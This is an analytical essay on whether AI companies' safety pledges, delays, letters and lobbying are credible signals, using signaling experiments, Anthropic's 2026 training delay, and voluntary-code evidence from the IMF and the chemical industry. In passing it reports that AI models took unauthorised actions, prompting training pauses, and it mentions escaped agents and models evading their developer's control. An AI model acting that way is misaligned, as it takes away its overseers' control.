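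- *Reducible costs* come first, but the sender recovers some or all of them by following through. Someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more believable with the bags already packed, because packing is part of moving out.

Installment costs have a weakness that sunk costs lack, because the sender may stop incurring them. Quek notes that a sender may therefore also need to tie its hands, so that stopping carries a penalty.

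### What Quek's respondents believed

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited online in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Quek assigned people at random to one mechanism and one level of cost, then asked how likely X was to carry out the threat. The table gives the average answers, from 0 for very unlikely to 6 for very likely.

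| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs and tied hands, a high cost made the threat more believable than no cost, but a low cost did not help. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can backfire by suggesting that the sender could not bear a higher cost. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both levels. Quek claims in the abstract that high costs can improve credibility under every mechanism, but the evidence for installment costs is weak. Credibility under high installment costs differed significantly from credibility under low ones (*p* = 0.040), but not from credibility at no cost (*p* = 0.147).

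The evidence for the special strength of reducible costs is also weaker than it looks. X pays nothing whatever it does in all four "no cost" versions, yet their average scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. Differences in wording alone therefore changed the average more than moving from no cost to a high cost did in three of the four experiments. In the high-cost versions of both tied hands and reducible costs, X loses nothing if it follows through and 10 if it doesn't, and respondents gave the two almost the same score. The low-cost versions also scored close to each other. Scores for reducible costs rise steeply largely because the no-cost version scored low, possibly because of how Quek phrased it.

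The experiments measured what people believe, which can differ from what they have reason to believe. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about a free threat found it credible. In earlier games that Quek ran for money, senders with more at stake were more likely to pay for a signal, as the theory predicts, but receivers were no more likely to give way when the sender had paid. If the public reads company promises this way, a free signature will reassure many people, which gives a company good reason to sign even if it doesn't intend to keep its promise. Applying strangers' judgments of imaginary countries to companies is a stretch, but the results are a reason not to treat public confidence in a commitment as evidence that the commitment is credible.

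### The four mechanisms in AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies these mechanisms to AI. The examples in the table come from the study.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise change the cost? | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a sender that breaks the promise pays | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
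| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Licensing and registration requirements; investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Continuing verification of AI systems; tracking how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models |

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender suffers a loss if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which are lost whether or not the sender backs down. It also makes it easy to call any public commitment costly, whereas Rosenstock would not accept the statement alone as a signal of ethical intent. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a public commitment constrains a company only to the extent that the expected penalty for breaking it, *q* × *F*, is large. When no one monitors adherence,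 as with the 2023 White House commitments, *q* may be close to zero.

Most of the costs a company risks by signing the Seoul commitments or the Accord are tied-hands costs. Other costs begin when it carries out what it signed. An external auditor under the Accord would be an installment cost, though the company could later reduce it by hiring a cheaper auditor or giving the current one less to examine. Interpretability research, which helps people understand why a model behaves as it does, is a reducible cost if the company goes on to inspect its models carefully, because the resulting tools make inspection cheaper. But those tools may also help the company build better products. The more an investment pays back to any company, careful or not, the less it reveals about whether the company that made it is careful.

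CSET warns that companies may not think about these costs as governments do, and that their interests may differ from those of their home countries. The openness that makes a signal convincing can conflict with security and privacy. Rosenstock adds that cheap signals are easy to send without changing anything, but costly ones may be incompatible with competitive success. Similarly, in the model, no committed company will sign if the promise costs even a committed company more than signing is worth.

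Anthropic held back its first Claude chatbot until a rival had released something comparable, and the language model case study in CSET's study treated that decision as a costly signal of restraint. Three years later, Anthropic announced another delay, this time as a publicly traded company.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. In the newest example, Anthropic decided on its own to delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. It moved the start for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the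 decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, Anthropic also moved staff to security and monitoring work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones.

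By Amodei's account, Anthropic has mostly given up time. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. Weeks that have already passed are a sunk cost. The 14-day wait is an installment cost because it recurs with each new frontier model, and Anthropic could shorten or drop it.

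#### Would a less careful company have done the same?

Some of the expense is ordinary business spending. Model weights are among the most valuable things Anthropic owns, and a company with no interest in public safety would still want to protect them from thieves. The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than its length suggests. One commenter on a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another, who defends Anthropic, mentions that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to its nearest rival by waiting.

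The same defender points out that the delay was only one of several costly steps, and that moving researchers from capabilities to safety work was another. This is a good argument, because researchers who could improve the next model are scarce, and a company that only wanted good publicity would rather keep them where they were. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

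*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, criticises the delay, pointing out that no one outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. New models went on sale in September and on 9 November, so the delay affected a training run that customers could not see. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research.

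In the model's terms, the complaint is that *q* is small. That is largely justified, but *q* is not zero. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post expects that an employee would expose a fake pause, because Amodei had announced it so publicly. Tech Trenches itself reports that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. It accepts that something really was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. There is more reason to doubt that the delay was expensive than to doubt that it happened.

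#### The rise in the share price

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that Monday, at $106.45. At first sight this undermines the idea of a sacrifice, because the company's owners ended the day richer.

But much else was also moving the price. Anthropic was about to join MSCI's stock indexes, and funds that copy those indexes had to buy its shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the stock had already risen about 11% on the Friday, before the essay appeared. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated market report, lists the index change and an optimistic revenue estimate as good for the shares, and the delay as bad. A Chinese report, 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), does credit Amodei's safety plans with helping to ease investors' worries, along with the index change, favourable broker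 ratings and bargain hunting.

One day's move cannot show whether investors rewarded the delay, ignored it or marked the company down for it, because the shares might have risen 10% or 20% without the essay. The stock had been trading for less than two weeks and had already fallen below its offer price of $83 and recovered. Joining an index does not guarantee a rise. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). If Tech Trenches is right about the prospectus, investors had known about the delay for five weeks, so only the details were new.

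Even if investors did reward the delay, it could still be a costly signal, just as schooling is for Spence's workers, who earn more because of it. The reward undermines the signal if it covers the delay's costs for a company that doesn't care about safety, or if a company can collect it without delaying anything. If investors reliably paid 15% for a six-week pause, every developer would soon announce one, and the announcements would reveal little about who was committed to safety.

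The relevant reward is the one Anthropic expected when it decided on the delay, before it had a share price. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Companies fill prospectuses with warnings, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expected, but it suggests they saw the delay as an expense more than as a way to raise the share price.

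Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the broader claim about giving up revenue and lead. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice, for reasons outsiders can't easily see. The delay fits that mixed record. It is better evidence than any signature that Anthropic will give up some weeks for safety, because a company that didn't care would probably have kept more of its researchers on capabilities. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would give up a year or abandon a model for good. Amodei rejects a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

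Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei's essay recommends for the industry, so a critic could apply Fearon's point about half-hearted signals to it. That would be a little unfair, because a wait that binds every developer is easier on each of them, since no one falls behind, whereas Anthropic is serving its 14 days alone. One would expect a company that cares about both safety and staying in front to accept a short wait alone and a longer one if its competitors had to wait too. A company indifferent to safety could make the same offer if it was confident that the longer wait would never become law, but it would have less reason to adopt the 14-day wait.

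## What signing shows about a company's beliefs

Delays and penalties mostly bear on what a company will do. Commentators also use signatures to argue about what a company thinks, usually in three steps:

1. The company signed a text according to which AI poses severe risks.
2. Companies sign only what they believe.
3. So the company believes that AI poses severe risks.

A company can sign most shared frameworks without believing that its own models will become dangerous. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and stay below them. A company could sign that while thinking none of its models will ever come near a threshold, just as a landlord who expects no fire can agree to fit smoke alarms.

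The second premise is too strong. Google signed the whole EU Code while warning that it could harm European competitiveness. It is reasonable to assume only that a company that believes in the risks is more likely to sign than one that doesn't. The more reasons a company has to sign without believing in the risks, the less its signature reveals about its beliefs.

### The extinction statement and "Pacing the Frontier"

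The first premise holds best for short statements that commit the signer to nothing. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They signed as individuals. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Amodei under AI scientists and Altman under "other notable figures".

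This one-sentence statement about extinction contains no promise that a signatory could break. Signing it is therefore useless as evidence of restraint, but in one way it is clearer evidence of belief than signing an undertaking. A company may refuse an undertaking because of its cost or legal wording, whereas someone who refuses to sign this statement probably disagrees with it or dislikes how others will use it.

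Signing is just as easy for someone who doesn't believe the warning, though, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked that day whether it was a marketing ploy. Describing a technology as powerful enough to change the world can make a product look impressive. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent academic researchers, also signed, and a wish to sell chatbots doesn't explain their signatures well. The belief is therefore common enough among experts that Altman could easily hold it too, although their signatures don't show that he does.

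In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies say they see a "real risk" that AI development will speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

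OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI that improves itself. Neither endorsement included a promise about the company's own pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the company had a chance to make the text comfortable for itself before endorsing it. Anthropic doesn't endorse every letter. The software developer Simon Willison notes that its name was missing from another one that month, about models whose weights anyone can download, and that it published its own position three days later.

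Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the letter's phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's escaped software agents or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate but defends it on the grounds that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signers. He is probably right, but the ambiguity also makes it harder to tell what each signer believes.

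The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes comments from signers with very different views. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, would rather AI companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

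### Chief executives, staff and budgets

"The company believes" can mean that its chief executive believes something, that its staff do, or that the company plans and spends as if it were true. A chief executive's signature is direct evidence only of what the chief executive believes. The letter also gives a rough measure of what staff believe. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatures on the first evening with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

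| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are a poor estimate of how many employees are worried. Many may never have seen the letter, and signing was safer at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, than at a company whose leaders had stayed silent. *Pacing the Frontier* (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first day, when 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous. Anonymous signers gain no public credit, so vanity or career advantage is unlikely to explain their signatures, though they also risk less by signing.

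Staff and management can disagree. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a different letter urging their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected over those limits. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and had resigned by September. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a rush towards self-improving AI.

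The planning assumption is the hardest to see. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training after their models took unauthorised actions, while both were said to be working on more powerful models. A company may keep building because it believes the risks are severe. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, and that a careful company near the front can pull the others towards better practices. A company that thinks the risks are imaginary would also keep building, so continued training reveals almost nothing about a company's beliefs. Its budget and schedule would reveal more, for instance how much computing power it gives to safety research and whether its launch dates leave time to deal with a failed test.

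### Other reasons to sign

A company may sign to prevent a law from being passed. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Citizens who want a law must spend time and money campaigning for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would be worth $100 million to them and the campaign would cost $30 million. If companies voluntarily deliver $75 million of that benefit, the law would add only $25 million, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile and the companies avoid the most demanding quarter of the law. The paper also found that American firms cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, which fits the model if membership measures the threat of regulation.

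On this account, a company that thinks AI is harmless could sign a safety commitment and do much of what it promised. A company's motive for signing would show when legislators tried to make the same promise compulsory. A company that had signed to prevent a law would resist or offer something weaker, while one that believed in the risks would have less reason to do either.

Winning the government's goodwill was an obvious reason to sign the Accord. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* recalls that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company with that history might sign anything the president asked it to. A better test is whether its leaders express the same belief when the government disagrees. Amodei called for a slowdown in September,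 and Trump dismissed such calls as "negative forces", so a wish to please the White House can't explain Amodei's statement.

Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, even a company indifferent to safety has reason to sign, because signing may help it recruit. Mowshowitz suspects that some applicants name a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. To tell whether a company acts from belief or to attract recruits, an observer would look for safety work that applicants never hear about, or for practices that continue during a hiring freeze.

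The order in which companies take a position helps show whether peer pressure influenced them, because the first can't be following the others. According to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, almost eight weeks before the letter. Its call is therefore better evidence of belief than either company's endorsement in July, which came after hundreds of that company's employees had signed.

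Companies may also support rules that cost their rivals more, or that save all the leading developers money. UA.News reports that Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that a slowdown would suit the leading developers because each stronger model costs far more than the last. Jensen Huang, who doesn't think the industry needs to slow down, also has a commercial interest in his position, because his company, Nvidia, sells AI chips. A company would be more persuasive if it proposed rules that hurt it as much as its competitors and followed them before it had to, as Anthropic partly did when it delayed its next training run.

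### Lobbying, essays and investor warnings

How much a company spends on lobbying doesn't reveal its beliefs, because it can lobby for or against regulation. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 in California over the past year on policies favourable to data centres. Anthropic's draft federal bill is more revealing. The company wrote it for a few congressional offices, and the public learned of it in October only because Politico obtained it.

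Under the draft, developers would have to test their most powerful models and let independent evaluators examine them. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it was foreseeably and imminently likely to cause over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

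A company's support for letting judges halt a model is limited evidence that it believes such disasters could happen, because a company that considered them imaginary would expect no judge ever to use that power. Anthropic's support for testing and evaluation duties is stronger evidence, because those duties would cost it money whether or not a disaster was near.

Mowshowitz concludes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic fears the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it fears the government failing to enforce them against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, is milder in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. Bullock calls the bill reasonable but weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before the House, especially in the powers it gives the government to make new rules and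 order emergency shutdowns. He adds that a company could take safety seriously and still want to limit those powers if it feared that a hostile president would abuse them. Anthropic had grounds for that fear after its treatment in February and June.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the bill would override state laws because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't also limit regulation, and Anthropic wanted a text that could move forward. Fear of one president doesn't explain that provision. Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws. Mowshowitz, who reproduces Cimino's explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company doesn't circulate terms it would find unacceptable, so the draft shows what Anthropic could accept. That is a fair inference about its priorities,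 but a company can think the risks are severe and still bargain badly or selfishly.

By 30 November Amodei was asking for more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists his five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. He wants federal law to be mostly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm.

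Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and proof that safeguards are adequate before a developer passes each threshold. The limits could rise over time. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

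The two proposals would constrain their supporters to different degrees. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to be able to block training or release. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI relies on agreement between developers and names no one to check compliance and no penalty. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the score is hard to compare between companies. So Amodei's essay is somewhat better evidence that he thinks the danger justifies outside control. Neither author risked much, though, because Congress had not passed a federal AI law, and supporting a strict rule has few consequences when it is unlikely to pass. A company's position on a bill close to a vote would be much stronger evidence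 of what it believes.

Companies also describe risks to their investors, and securities law penalises misleading statements. A general warning, like the one in Anthropic's prospectus about the cost of safety measures, is weak evidence of belief. An unusually specific warning, or one that changed from year to year, would be stronger evidence.

Internal documents would often be even better evidence, because their writers weren't trying to impress the public. But a memo expressing concern about a model shows only what its writer thought. A budget that set aside money in case a model had to be cancelled would show that the company had planned for the danger.

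### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In 2025, David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* extends the charge to the leading AI companies in general, on the grounds that legislators lack expertise and turn to the firms they mean to regulate, which then often write the rules.

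A company can capture regulation by making rules so strict that smaller rivals can't afford to comply, or by keeping them too weak to constrain it. Anthropic's proposals don't fit the strict kind well, because most start-ups would be exempt. The framework on which it based the draft bill would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The draft fits the weak kind better, because it sets a high bar for halting a model and places limits on the states.

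The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture takes years and happens mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI regulation in public and much of the public distrusts the industry. He argues that business loses power over an issue as the issue becomes politically prominent. Anthropic circulated the draft bill privately, as the critics would expect, but it promised to revise it within days of the leak, which supports Tabarrok's argument.

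Even if the critics are right about the motive, Anthropic's leaders may not be lying about the danger, since people can profit from warnings they believe. If a company would have signed or lobbied for profit alone, its doing so isn't evidence either way about whether it believes in the risks.

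## What signatures to voluntary codes predicted in other industries

Outsiders who can't tell why a company signed can still watch what it does afterwards. AI companies have been signing shared frameworks only since 2023, but chemical makers, ski resorts, power companies and national governments have made similar promises for much longer, and researchers have followed some of them for a decade or more. These researchers have studied both whether signatories behave better than others and whether signing makes them behave better, which are easy to confuse.

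A *selection effect* is a difference between signatories and others that existed before signing and influenced who signed. The *effect of signing* is the change in conduct that signing itself causes.

### A gap of 25 points and an effect of 3

Suppose an auditor scores companies on safety from 0 to 100, once before a shared framework appears and again two years after some of them sign it. The scores are hypothetical.

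| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 65 | 70 | +5 |
| Other companies | 43 | 45 | +2 |
| Gap | 22 | 25 | +3 |

Signatories were already 22 points ahead of the other companies before anyone signed, and 25 points ahead afterward. They gained 5 points, but the other companies gained 2 without signing, so signatories would probably have gained about 2 anyway. The estimated effect of signing is therefore 3 points, assuming both groups would otherwise have improved equally.

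A hospital choosing an AI supplier wants the safer company, however it became safer, so the hospital should look at the 25-point gap. A government deciding whether to organise another pledge should look at the 3 points, because most of the gap would exist without a pledge. A signature can therefore be excellent evidence about a company without changing anything the company does. If every company signs a pledge and it makes all of them safer, a signature doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

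The estimate of 3 points is wrong if the two groups were already improving at different rates. Suppose that in the two years before the first audit, signatories had risen from 60 to 65 and the others from 41 to 43. In that case, signatories were already gaining 3 points more than the others, and signing added nothing. The estimate could also be too low. Some companies may have improved early so that they could sign, in which case the framework caused part of the original 22-point lead. Or customers may have begun to expect the same standards of everyone, so companies that never signed improved too.

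### High compliance with easy promises

By the 1990s, several political scientists had found that governments usually comply with their treaties even though violations rarely bring punishment, and had concluded that enforcement mattered less than people thought. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but not the conclusion.

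They imagine a school-board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget did any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and to fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts few wrong notes in either district and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

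Governments also choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to keep breaking. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that the treaties require little. Downs and colleagues measure how much a treaty requires by its *depth of cooperation*, which is how far states must depart from what they would have done without it.

Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In the paper's example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish the other for cheating by raising its own tariffs again for a time. The threat of a two-period punishment is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend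 on the model's assumptions, but the pattern should hold for any promise that becomes more tempting to break as it requires more.

So a count of the promises AI companies have kept is of little use unless it accounts for how hard each one was to keep. To estimate what a signatory would have done without the agreement, Downs and colleagues suggest using its conduct at the time of signing or extending the trend from earlier years. They admit that both methods are crude.

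### The dispute over Article VIII

Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for trade and other everyday transactions. Refusing to sign brings no direct punishment, as with the AI frameworks of 2023 and 2024. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than comparable countries to impose restrictions. She argued that a government puts its reputation at stake by signing, which is Fearon's idea of tying one's hands.

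Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) reanalysed Simmons's data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. A treaty *constrains* governments if signing it makes them behave better, and *screens* them if it admits mainly those that would have behaved well anyway. Von Stein found that much of the improvement came before signing. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years before they signed. This is partly because IMF staff pressed countries to remove restrictions before urging them to sign.

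Some traits that lead a government to sign, such as a real belief in open markets, don't appear in any dataset. Von Stein therefore estimated the decision to sign and later conduct together. If countries that sign despite seeming unlikely to do so also behave better than their recorded traits predict, she attributes the better behaviour to some unrecorded trait and not to the treaty. She estimated that signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year of liberalisation, and had almost no effect from the second year on. She concluded that selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the treaty's apparent effect.

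Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking a promise has serious consequences, governments that expect to break it won't sign, and those that do sign will try harder to keep it. If a government reforms so that it can sign, they count that reform as an effect of the treaty too.

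Simmons and Hopkins also objected to von Stein's statistics. She had changed several parts of the analysis at once, including how it accounted for the passage of time. When they kept her other choices and added only the correction for selection, the estimated effect fell from 14 points to 10 in the first year and from 16 to 13 in the next. Selection alone therefore explained only a small part of the disagreement. They also showed that one variable in her model identified signatories almost perfectly, which makes such a model's estimates unreliable.

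They preferred to match each new signatory with a country that hadn't signed but was similar in recent restrictions, wealth, openness to foreign capital and many other characteristics. This produced an estimated effect of 24 points in the year after signing, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 43.

| Comparison | How much less likely signatories were to restrict payments |
|---|---|
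| Raw shares in the data, 26% of signatories' years against 76% of other countries' years | 50 points |
| Simmons in 2000, adjusting for recorded differences | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein, also adjusting for unrecorded traits | 13 points in the first year of liberalisation, then almost nothing |
| Simmons and Hopkins, comparing matched countries | 24 points in the year after signing |

Matching can't remove differences that no one recorded, so von Stein's worry about unseen motives remains. Simmons and Hopkins also found matches for only 42 to 47 of 66 new signatories, and about two-thirds of the signatories in the matched sample still had restrictions in the year before they signed. Their estimate mostly describes governments that hadn't reformed in advance, which had the most left to change. Both sides may be partly right if signing changed the conduct of late reformers and only recorded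 what early reformers had already done.

Even the largest adjusted estimate is little more than half the raw gap. But the raw gap made a signature useful to foreign investors, who wanted to know which governments would not restrict payments. Von Stein thinks the signature worked as a signal because a country had to do demanding work before the IMF would encourage it to sign. The AI frameworks have no such entry requirement, so a company with no safety policy could sign the Seoul commitments.

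The effect of signing also seems to depend on what is promised. Yon Lupu, who studied selection into human rights treaties, found that ratifying the United Nations convention on discrimination against women significantly improved women's rights. He found that ratifying the convention against torture or the covenant on civil and political rights had no significant effect on torture and unlawful killing. Methods for separating the effect of signing from selection are improving, but Simmons herself later called them "highly imperfect".

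### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry is a closer parallel to AI, because the signatories were companies and the public was afraid of them. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, notes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe.

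Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. A company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no one for falling short.

#### King and Lenox's comparison of 1,500 firms

Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. American law required the plants to report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, then compared each plant's total emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size making the same kind of product.

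Members were larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox suggest that dirtier firms had more to gain from the protection of membership, since after an accident a member could claim to have followed accepted practice. Many members already belonged to the association when it adopted the code, so pollution may not have been their reason for joining. But firms that joined later were also dirtier than average. The worked examples assumed that committed companies are at least as likely to sign as others, which may well have been false here.

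The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the study, so many members could point to real progress, but other companies made more. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. A member's report on its own emissions would not have revealed this, because estimating how much of the progress would have happened anyway requires a comparison with non-members.

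The evidence that membership did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did no good. Members also improved more slowly relative to their own sectors, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms. They point out that the programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it and pushed them to improve. Comparing members with those companies would then make the programme look worse than it was.

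#### Dow's plants in New Jersey and Louisiana

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the selection problem by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant under study. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the method with the chemical company Dow. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Dow is then more likely to join, and if it does, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant although nothing about that plant has changed. If the Louisiana plant's pollution then changes, membership is the likely cause.

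The method assumes that the clean-up in New Jersey doesn't directly help Dow reduce pollution in Louisiana, for instance by teaching its engineers a cheaper technique. If it did, membership would look better for the environment than it was.

Across 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. One explanation is that membership eased pressure from regulators and campaigners, and some companies then spent less on controlling pollution.

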